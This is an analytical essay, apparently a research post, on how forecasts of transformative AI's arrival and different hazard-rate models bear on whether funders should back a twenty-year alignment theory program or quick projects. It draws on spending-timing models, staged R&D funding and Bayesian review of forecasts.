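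Taken literally, the forecasts imply a falling hazard rate for the weaker milestone, since its median moved later by almost one and a half years per year. For the stronger milestone, they imply a steeply rising rate, about four times as high in 2032 as it is today. In the exponential model, that rate would have to grow about 20% a year, from roughly 5% now to 19% in 2032.

Neither result is very reliable, because there was a lot of news that year. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* says that opinion swung from scepticism about short timelines in 2025 to many experts predicting an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026. If the forecasters believed in a constant hazard rate and the year's news brought their date forward by eight or nine months, the median for the stronger milestone would have moved exactly as it did. News often shifts forecasts by that much. In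 the four years before Todd wrote his 2025 article, the average Metaculus estimate of the wait for AGI fell from fifty years to five.

The forecast date for the weaker question may also have moved for reasons that have little to do with AI's abilities. Forecasters could push it back because they doubt that anyone will soon run the tests the question depends on.

The median forecast also depends on who is forecasting. A person who never returns to the site leaves their old date in place, which looks like a steeply rising hazard rate. New participants can shift the median without anyone changing their mind. Even a careful person's forecast can be unstable. Demski said that his median was decades away after conversations with Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after conversations with Kokotajlo. The test would work better on a fixed group of forecasters who update every few months and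 record how far each piece of news moved them. If the group is unbiased, good and bad surprises should roughly cancel out over many years, and the remaining movement would show whether the hazard rate is rising.

### What to watch over the next few years

Several observations before about 2031 would separate the shapes better than Metaculus can:

| Observation | Roughly constant | Rising | Rising, then falling |
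|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on Epoch's index | Stays near 15 points a year | Well above 15 and speeding up | Drops well below 15 after about 2028 |
| Growth of AI chip capacity | Steady | Steady or faster, or slower with AI research making up for it | Clearly below 3.3-fold a year |
| Research effort gained per index point | Level | Climbs towards 15% or beyond | Climbs, then stalls |
| Messy real-world work | Improves little as scores rise | Improves along with scores | Improves, then stalls |

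Chips and power should give the earliest warning, because companies have to order factories and power stations years before they can use them. If those orders stop growing in 2027, a slowdown around 2030 becomes likely, even if new models are still improving. But slower chip growth doesn't prove that the hazard rate has fallen. If the index still gains 15 points a year with fewer new chips, better algorithms have made up the difference, and AI may have found those algorithms.

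A better measure of research effort would help most with the dispute over feedback. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial of how much researchers gain from a more capable model, and ask companies to publish what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI for research. Until then, the estimate rests on surveys. Todd reports that Anthropic's staff estimated they were about twice as productive with AI in February 2026, and four times as productive with Mythos soon afterwards. That doubling is a gain of about 10% per index point, which is below the threshold, if Mythos was 7.5 points better than its predecessor, but over 30% per point if it was only 2.5 points better.

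Performance on messy tasks is the most direct evidence about the threshold. *what the hell happened with agi timelines in 2026* (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy tasks among the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. Experiments that try to measure this gap include a simulated vending-machine business and a real café and shop, where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. If these managers become competent as test scores rise, the scores are probably measuring progress towards transformative AI, and a rising hazard rate becomes much more plausible. If they keep failing while the scores climb, Benson-Tilsen's view becomes more plausible. An AI that invented a theory as original as Shannon's would be strong evidence against his view, stronger than several more years of steady gains on the index.

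## Weighting research by how much it matters when AI arrives

A program's value depends on when AI arrives as well as on its survival probability, because the same finished theory could matter more in some futures than in others. An alignment theory that matured in year 20 might be the best one available if AI arrives in year 21. If AI instead arrives in year 45, governments may have spent decades on the problem and found something better, or the theory may have had time to become standard practice. A funder has to decide how much weight to give each of these futures.

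### Adding up the arrival dates

Let w(t) be the weight for arrival in year t, meaning how much the finished research would improve the outcome if AI arrived then. Let q(t) be the share of probability in that year, as seen from today. The expected value of a program that matures in year T is

V(T) = the sum of q(t) × w(t) over all years t after T

If every weight is 1, this sum equals the survival probability S(T) minus the probability that AI never arrives. The sum leaves out those futures because an alignment theory would have little use in them. If a program has a 40% chance of maturing in time, and 10 of those percentage points come from futures in which AI never arrives, its expected value is about 0.30.

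Suppose the hazard rate is a constant 5% a year, so the twenty-year program has a 37% chance of maturing in time. With equal weights, it is worth 0.37 of its full value. If the funder then decides that research matters half as much when AI arrives after year 20, the program's value drops to 0.18, although its chance of maturing in time is still 37%. The two-year project loses only a fifth of its value, from 0.90 to 0.72, because most of its value comes from arrivals before year 20. The program's full value now has to be more than 3.9 times the project's, instead of 2.5 times, for it to be the better grant.

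### Why early arrivals might count for more

Total effort is the main reason. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years ("soon") with work aimed at the fifty years after that ("later"). In his simpler model, the value of a little extra work on the soon problem, divided by its value on the later one, is the product of three ratios:

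(probability of soon / later) × (relevance of today's work, soon / later) × (total work, later / soon)

The last ratio is inverted because research has diminishing returns. When nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds roughly the same chance of solving it. The value of an extra year of work is then proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work that people will have done by the time they need the solution. If the later problem will receive ten times as much work, an extra year spent on it adds a tenth as much. Doing that year of work early doesn't make it more valuable, because solving an easy problem first leaves one fewer for everyone else.

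Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. Multiplied together, these make soon work about 3.3 times as valuable. Individual answers varied so much that combining the lowest answer to each question gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. The result also depends on the 1/x rule. If the value of extra work fell with the square root of the total instead, the 10 would become 3.2 and the two kinds of work would be about equally valuable.

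Cotton-Barratt also modeled the opposite assumption about future effort, in which work done today attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. A 1% boost today would then still be a 1% boost whenever AI arrives. With the same researchers' estimates, this model made work aimed at AI arriving later about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at AI arriving soon. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

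The first ratio has changed most visibly since 2015, when Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought AI was about a fifth as likely to arrive within twenty years as in the following fifty. In Ord's 2026 forecast, AI is two to three times as likely to arrive in the earlier period as in the later one. This change alone raises both of Cotton-Barratt's results at least tenfold. The total-work ratio has probably moved the other way, because many more people now work on scenarios in which AI arrives soon.

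However, the argument from total effort is much weaker for research that takes twenty years. If AI arrives in year 25, a twenty-year program will have finished only if it began by year 5. The money and people that join the field in year 15 will add a lot to the total, but too late to start and finish such a program. So a funder shouldn't assume that a later generation will do the slow research that matters if AI arrives late. They could finish it only if AI arrives much later still, or if AI tools have made the research much faster.

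Another reason to favour early arrivals is that we know more about present conditions than later ones. In his 2014 essay on the timing of work, Ord called the difficulty of foreseeing what will be needed nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may discover that another part of the problem mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation was the better approach. He thought specific research done at that time could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later. But he thought work that sets a better direction, trains people or brings in others could be worth ten times as much if done early. Nearsightedness is less of a problem for building up money, political influence and skilled people, because they can be redirected as needs become clear.

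A twenty-year theory program is specific research, so it has this problem, and a funder should ask how much of its value would remain if AI turned out to work differently. But Ord was writing when surveys put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, and he saw plenty of time to wait. He also allowed that some early research is needed to learn whether a risk is real or to make the subject respectable to academics. A commenter added that doing interesting research attracts researchers better than talking about research does. If the slow program trains people who could work on something else, it keeps part of its value even if the theory was a mistake.

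The main reply to Ord's 2026 essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, came from Greenblatt, the Redwood Research researcher whose estimate of AI's productivity gains appeared earlier. He agreed with Ord that forecasts should cover a wide range of dates but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He argued that fewer people are working on the problem now, and that early arrival is easier to plan for because less will have changed by then. He also thought that early arrival is riskier and that people think more practically about events that are close. He expected work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI comes early.

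Higher risk is a reason to give early arrivals more weight only if the research can reduce it. Suppose a theory would prevent a quarter of AI takeovers. It would lower a 40% risk by ten percentage points and a 20% risk by five. But Benson-Tilsen, in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, thinks alignment is so hard that nobody will solve it within five years. If he is right, early arrival is extremely dangerous but alignment research can do almost nothing about it, so those years should get a low weight even if AI is likely to arrive then.

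### Why late arrivals might count for more

Ord's essay for Forethought makes the best-known recent case for slow work. He accepts that society should hedge against early arrival by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for it than its probability alone would justify. He thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little, but he suspects that professionals who already work on AI risk have gone past hedging and are betting on early arrival. He isn't sure, because it is hard to see everyone's work at once. One commenter thought he was wrong about the hedging, since researchers working on problems other than alignment rarely explain how anyone would solve them if AI came soon.

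Cotton-Barratt's rule of diminishing returns gives a rough standard for the whole portfolio. If success at each arrival date depends on the logarithm of the effort aimed at it, and all dates are equally important, effort should be divided in proportion to the probability of each date. With a constant hazard rate of 5%, 37% of the effort should go to work aimed at arrivals after year 20. In the reference case with a rising rate, the share is 16%. A funder who believes in the rising model should therefore still support slow research if nobody else does, but might reasonably stop once other funders have covered that 16%.

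Benson-Tilsen's complaint about funders who all choose from the top of the same list is about this last point, since none of them checks what the others fund. His argument depends on slow research being neglected, which a funder can check by counting the programs and their staff. It doesn't depend on his own late forecast for AGI, which has a median around 2075 and only a 3% to 10% chance of arrival in the next ten to fifteen years.

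Ord also argues that the world will change. By 2035, different companies may lead AI, the core technology may be different, and public feeling about AI may be much stronger. Work tailored to today's companies and politicians would then lose value, and ideas that are hopeless now might become practical. This conflicts with Greenblatt's claim that work for early arrival transfers well to later arrival, and the disagreement affects the grant. Under the constant model, the twenty-year program has to be worth 2.5 times as much if the two-year project's results stay fully useful, but only 1.5 times as much if they are useless for arrivals after year 20. Under the rising model, the figure falls from 6 to 5. Results about one company's current model will probably become outdated, but a general method for testing models may not.

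Some work also grows with time. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. Twenty years at those rates would multiply its resources by a factor of 7 to 87. A theory program benefits from this kind of growth if its first members train others, who train others in turn, but not if it remains a small team that publishes little and takes no students.

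MacAskill and Taylor compare three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. Because preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, they multiply how much a person can reduce the risk of takeover by how good the future would be without one. On their separate estimates, a future without takeover is worth 1.3 or 1.5 times as much if automation comes in 2035 as it is if automation comes in 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. It is worth 1.9 or 1.6 times as much with automation in 2035 as with automation in 2045, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by 2045.

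They conclude that people who can start direct work on takeover risk now should concentrate on AI arriving in the earlier part of the next ten years, and funders on the later part, since it takes time to spend large sums well. For work that would improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, they favour focusing on arrivals more than ten years away. A twenty-year alignment program matures after the latest date they consider. Taken at face value, their estimates give an arrival in 2045 between half and two thirds of the weight of one in 2035, before accounting for any difference in how much the research could reduce the risk. That is close to the halving in the earlier example. But they say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day, so the estimates are too unstable to base a grant decision on.

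In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney tentatively proposes planning for a single date, the 30th percentile of a person's forecast, which falls in about year 7 under the constant model and year 8 under the rising one. He says that in theory people should weigh their impact across all dates, and that they should specialise, with staff at leading AI companies concentrating on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones. He therefore doesn't intend funders to apply the single date to every grant, which would rule out all twenty-year programs, however valuable. A funder with several grants to make can aim different grants at different timelines.

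### Two models of when to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a version of the weighted sum in which the weights depend on the funder's spending. For each year, it multiplies the chance that AGI arrives by the chance that it goes well, then reduces the product by 2% a year to allow for other catastrophes. The chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as the funder accumulates research and influence over AI companies. Money the funder doesn't spend earns a return. A computer then searches for the spending plan with the highest total.

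The model represents arrival dates with a log-normal distribution, which has a long right tail, fitted to two points of the user's forecast. The best plan was to spend roughly 5% to 35% of capital a year during the 2020s, while the authors put actual spending at no more than 3%. For a hard alignment problem, the best rate was 35% with a median arrival date of 2030, but only about 5% or 6% with a median of 2050. Much of this difference comes from the S-shaped curve. When success is unlikely without a lot more research, a funder with decades to spare does best to save until they can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, but a funder who expects AGI in eight years can't wait that long.

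Influence also pushes spending forward, because it is assumed to lose half its value in less than three years and to become more expensive as other groups compete for it. In a later test that varied nearly all the inputs, the best fixed spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. Getting the rate right sometimes made little difference. For the hard problem with a 2050 median, the best plan beat a steady 4% by less than 2%.

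The model has about forty adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each, sometimes no more. One input is the starting fund of $4 billion. More than half of the wealth behind that figure belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after the authors published. They think the model's biggest weakness is how it handles research by outsiders, particularly when AGI arrives late. The model also leaves out any effect that spending has on when AGI arrives, and any help that AI gives to safety research.

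Michael Dickens asked a simpler version of the question in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* In his model, a funder chooses once a decade how much to spend on research and invests the rest. AGI's arrival date and the amount of research needed both follow log-normal distributions. Everyone dies if AGI arrives before the funder has paid for enough research; otherwise humanity survives and can use the remaining money.

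With a median arrival date of 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year. It is 5% for the first decade if the median is ten years away, and zero for the first fifty years if the median is a century away. The rates are lower than Cook and Corlouer's partly because Dickens gives value to money left over after AGI. In an earlier version that gave this money no value, the best plan was to spend a much larger share each decade, and sometimes everything. The model leaves out influence over AI companies and the risk of extinction from other causes. In the comments, Dickens reran it for people instead of money, assuming that recruiting and training bring a 20% yearly return. The best plan was then to only recruit and train until 2050.

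Both models support spending faster if AI is likely to arrive sooner. Neither can help a funder choose between the quick project and the slow program, because in both models money turns into research immediately. Cook and Corlouer include a setting in which each step of research makes the next more expensive. It raised the best spending rate, but so did the opposite setting, and they hadn't worked out why.

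The log-normal curve also determines the shape of the hazard rate. In Cook and Corlouer's case with a median of 2040, the rate starts near 1% a year, peaks at about 4.5% around 2030 and then slowly falls. Neither model therefore tests a hazard rate that keeps rising. Cook and Corlouer note that in a second version of their model, giving more probability to the next few years would raise early spending.

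### Late weights when the hazard rate rises

A high weight on late arrivals helps a slow program less if the hazard rate is rising, because late arrivals are then less likely. Suppose the slow program is worth only twice as much as the two-year project at any given arrival date. For the funder to justify it, arrivals after year 20 would have to count for 1.5 times as much as earlier ones under the constant model, and five times as much under the rising model.

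The difference is greater if the weight grows gradually, for instance because results spread from one company to the next. If AI has not arrived when the program matures in year 20, the constant model gives an even chance of at least fourteen more years to use and spread the theory. In the rising model, the median remaining wait is less than three years, so a late arrival usually comes in year 22 or 23, when the theory has hardly had time to spread.

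The table shows how many times as much as the two-year project the program has to be worth if the weight changes at a continuous rate with each later year of arrival:

| Weight for each later year of arrival | Constant | Rising |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 3% a year | 4.2 times | 8.3 times |
| Stays the same | 2.5 times | 6.0 times |
| Grows by 3% a year | 1.4 times | 4.5 times |

In the constant model, growth in the weight cancels part of the hazard, so a 5% hazard with 3% growth gives the same comparison as a 2% hazard with no growth. If the weight grew by 5% a year or more, the sum would be infinite, which is a sign that such growth can't continue indefinitely. In the rising model, the hazard rate eventually exceeds any steady growth rate in the weight, so the sum stays finite.

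A funder who expects the hazard rate to rise should therefore be wary of a proposal that relies on large benefits in the distant future. Even if those benefits are real, the program will probably have only a few years to produce them before AI arrives. A stronger proposal would argue that the theory is valuable as soon as it matures, or that the people and partial results will be useful well before year 20.

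## Reviewing a long program as the years pass

A funder who starts a twenty-year program doesn't have to pay for all twenty years. If the program has run on schedule for ten years and transformative AI has not arrived, the survival probabilities behind the original grant are out of date, because they included the risk of arrival in the first decade.

### The chance of surviving the second decade

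The chance that AI will not have arrived by year 20, given that it has not arrived by year 10, is

S(20)/S(10)

Under the constant, rising and unknown-constant models alike, AI has not arrived by year 10 in 607 of 1,000 possible futures. By year 20, it still has not arrived in 368 of those 607 under the constant model, 156 under the rising model and 435 under the unknown-constant model. So if AI has not arrived by year 10, the chance that it will still not have arrived by year 20 is 61%, 26% and 72% respectively.

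All three figures are about 1.65 times their starting values of 37%, 16% and 44%. But the risk over the program's remaining ten years differs between the models. The constant model is memoryless, so the second decade is as risky as the first. Under the rising model, the second decade carries 2.7 times as much hazard as the first. Under the unknown-constant model, ten years without AI arriving have lowered the estimated hazard rate from 6.5% to 3.9%.

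The probability of those ten years was the same under all three models, so a funder who started with equal confidence in each should still be equally confident in them. The funder should therefore put the probability of survival to year 20 at 53%, the average of the three models' probabilities.

### Whether to finish

Money already spent is gone whether or not the program continues. In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, Roberts and Weitzman (1981) therefore count only the expected cost of completing a project from its present stage. For a research program, most of that cost is the value of the other work the same people could do.

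Suppose the team could complete one quick project every two years, each worth 1 if it matures before AI arrives. Over twenty years the team could do ten of these, and over the last ten years only five. Under the rising model, the ten projects have a combined expected value of 5.5 and the last five, judged in year 10, have 2.7. Dividing by the program's own chance of survival shows how many timely quick projects its results must be worth:

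| Model | Chance of surviving the second decade | Value needed to start | Value needed to finish from year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 61% | 16 projects | 6.2 projects |
| Rising | 26% | 35 projects | 10.4 projects |
| Unknown-constant | 72% | 14 projects | 5.7 projects |

(The earlier multiples of 2.5 and 6 were much lower because they set the whole program against a single quick project of the same cost.)

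Under the rising model, a program worth 20 quick projects was a mistake to start, because its expected value was 20 × 0.156, or 3.1, and the team could have produced 5.5 by other means. In year 10 the same program is worth finishing, because its expected value is now 20 × 0.257, or 5.1, against 2.7 for the alternative. A program worth 8 quick projects should stop in year 10, because its expected value is 2.1, which is below the same 2.7. Under either of the other models, the funder should finish both programs.

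The answer assumes that ten years of work remain. If the team now needs fourteen, a program has to be worth 33 quick projects under the rising model, so the one worth 20 should stop too. The answer also depends on how valuable the team's quick projects would be. People who have spent a decade on abstract theory may not be much good at quick engineering projects. If their quick projects would be worth only half as much as assumed, the threshold falls from 10.4 to 5.2, and the team should finish the program worth 8.

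### Paying for one stage at a time

If the funder can stop at a review, a program may be worth starting even when paying for all of it would be a bad deal. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin made this argument in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, about American plans to turn coal into liquid fuel. The government was debating whether to launch a crash program, and the three economists thought it should ask whether the fuel looked promising enough to justify one more round of research. With data from 1980, they found a $10 billion development program worth beginning even if the fuel was expected to cost up to $11 a barrel more than imported oil. Nobody would build the industry at that price, but the program might show that the true cost was lower, and the government could stop if it didn't.

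The same reasoning applies to an uncertain hazard rate. Suppose the rate is either 10% or 2% a year, with even odds, and never changes. The program's first five years cost $2 million. If AI has not arrived by year 5, the funder must then commit $38 million to run the remaining fifteen years. By that point, the funder will have learned which rate is correct. Results that mature in time are worth as much as $70 million of the funder's other grants.

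| Hazard rate | Chance of reaching year 5 | Chance of surviving from year 5 to year 20 | Expected value in year 5 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 22% | $15.6 million | Stop |
| 2% | 90% | 74% | $51.9 million | Continue |

A funder who commits at the outset to both stages loses $2.5 million on average. A funder who waits until year 5 to decide on the second stage gains $4.3 million on average, although the first $2 million will more likely than not produce nothing useful.

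The first stage has to be cheap enough to be worth funding, which in this example means less than $6.3 million. The uncertainty about the rate also has to be large. If the two possible rates were 7% and 5%, the funder would stop in year 5 either way, so there would be no point in starting. Roberts and Weitzman reach the same conclusion for uncertain benefits, finding that greater uncertainty lowers the expected benefit at which it still makes sense to continue.

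A review is useful only if the funder has learned something by then. If the only news by year 5 is that AI has not arrived, the program has a 53% chance of maturing in time and an expected value of $37.3 million. That is just short of the $38 million still needed, so the funder stops and loses the first $2 million. I would therefore schedule the first review of a program starting now for around 2031, when the funder should be able to tell more from chip supply and the pace of AI research about where the hazard rate is heading.

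Drug companies depend heavily on being able to abandon failing drugs. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (2022) estimates that about 7% of drugs get from discovery to approval and that late trials account for about 80% of the cost. If companies dropped the other 93% before late trials began, they would save 93% × 80%, or 74%, of the cost of carrying every drug through to the end. They save less when some drugs fail later. An alignment program gets a similar benefit if a few theorists do the early work and the expensive testing comes later, but much less if it pays the same twenty salaries every year.

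A program doesn't need constant review. Weitzman and colleagues suspected that three or four chances to stop are practically as good as an unlimited number. Too many could do harm, since good researchers may refuse to join a program that could close in any year. *Sequential Search with Planning* (2026) points out that Roberts and Weitzman treat the next stage as an option that is always free to take up. In its model, a planner pays more at the outset for a longer horizon and pays again to change it. A funder who hires for five years may likewise find it expensive to keep the team together for another fifteen.

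### Updating between the models

At each review, the funder should also update how likely each model is to be right. For any two models, this means multiplying the old odds between them by the ratio of their probabilities for what has happened since the last review.

A year without arrival favours whichever model made arrival less likely that year. From year 10 on, this is the constant model, and each year without arrival favours it more strongly than the one before. If the two models are equally probable in year 10, five more years without arrival raise the constant model's probability to 57%, and ten raise it to 70%.

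Evidence about capabilities can easily outweigh this. Suppose the odds are even in year 10 and the next year brings two pieces of news: AI has not arrived, and an outside group reports that AI research is moving twice as fast as before. The chance of a quiet year was 95.1% under the constant model and 92.0% under the rising one. The funder judges that such a report had a 10% chance of appearing that year if the hazard rate is constant and a 30% chance if it is rising. The new odds, constant to rising, are

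(0.951 × 0.10) : (0.920 × 0.30) = 0.095 : 0.276

or about 26:74. The quiet year alone would have made them 51:49. With nine years to go, the program's chance of maturing in time is 37%, instead of the 46% it would have been without the report. It would take about eleven quiet years from year 10 to cancel the effect of that one report, by which time the program should have finished.

The weak point is that the 10% and the 30% are guesses. Forecasters can avoid some of the guessing by publishing probabilities in advance. When METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, Lifland and colleagues took this to imply that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast. They could check this against forecasts less than three months old, in which even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. A rival model that had given it a 20% chance would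 have become at least five times as likely relative to theirs. A low probability alone isn't enough to reject a model, because its rivals may have given the event an even lower one.

They then kept only the model runs that matched the new evidence. When they required a speed-up of 1.7 times in November, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because in most of the runs that matched November alone, progress accelerated faster over those six months than it apparently did in reality.

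The report could be wrong. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. It also said progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said publishing the details could show other companies how to go faster.

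In the example, suppose the same report also had a 10% chance of appearing by mistake, whichever model is right. The probabilities become 19% and 37%, and the evidence favours the rising model by a factor of about two instead of three. The funder should also avoid counting the same news twice. Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, so anyone who had taken that into account learned less from METR's figure of 1.9.

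### What better timelines are worth

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken forecast. He extended the spending model he had built with Corlouer and compared a short forecast of AGI, with a median of 2027, and a medium one, with a median of 2039. If a funder goes from being nearly certain of one forecast to being nearly certain of the other, changing the spending plan to match improves the chance that AGI goes well. His summary puts the gain at 40% for moving from medium to short timelines and 20% for moving from short to medium.

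The summary seems to have reversed the two directions. In his worked example of medium difficulty, correcting a belief in medium timelines raises the chance of success from 17.8% to 21.3%, a gain of 20%. Correcting a belief in short timelines raises it from 12.7% to 17.2%, a gain of 35%. He also writes that people who are mistakenly confident in short timelines gain the most. When he modelled a community's people and skills instead of its money, the gains were 18% for correcting a belief in medium timelines and 45% for short ones.

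These figures assume that the new belief is correct, that a single funder controls all the spending, and that this funder follows the best possible plan before and after the change. Cook guessed the model's inputs himself. He was less confident in these results than in his earlier ones and expected a more robust model to give smaller gains. He studied how fast to spend, which is not quite the same as whether to stop a program.

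One of his findings probably does carry over to the decision to stop or continue. Changing one's confidence in short timelines by less than ten percentage points brought almost no gain, and even moving from 40% to 60% brought very little. Similarly, a small change in the forecast can reverse a stop-or-continue decision only when the two options are nearly equal in value, and then the wrong choice loses little value. A review should therefore focus on questions whose answers could change the survival probability a lot, such as whether growth in computing power has stalled.

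### Two errors at review time

Moving the AI deadline back by a year each year, without estimating it again, is correct only if the hazard rate is known and constant. Under the rising model, the median wait for AI falls from 12 years at the start to about six after ten quiet years. A funder who still assumes a 12-year wait will put the program's chance of surviving the second decade at 61%, when the model gives 26%. Under the unknown-constant model, the median wait grows from 15 years to 25, so a funder who still assumes the original wait will be too pessimistic.

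The AI Futures Project's forecasters re-estimate their dates every few months, so Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder could move earlier in April 2026 even though none had arrived. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* left the dates nearly unchanged but added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. New data won't always make a forecast more precise. The AI Futures Project explained in one reply that if AI starts to look further off, the forecasters may become less certain, because the remaining probability spreads over more years.

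The opposite error is to treat a missed early forecast as proof that AI is far off. In his essay for Forethought, Ord predicts that some people will make this error in 2027, because so many heard of the *AI 2027* scenario and the press often reported it as a precise prediction. Suppose a funder thinks two views are equally likely: a fast view, with a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, and a slow view, with a 5% chance. If AI has not arrived by then, the probability of the fast view falls to about 34%, which is still too high to ignore in a program with years left to run.

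In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later and now thought fully autonomous coding was likely in the early 2030s. Ten months later, he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, during 2027. A funder who had extended a slow program in January because of the later forecast would have needed to review that decision before the end of the year.
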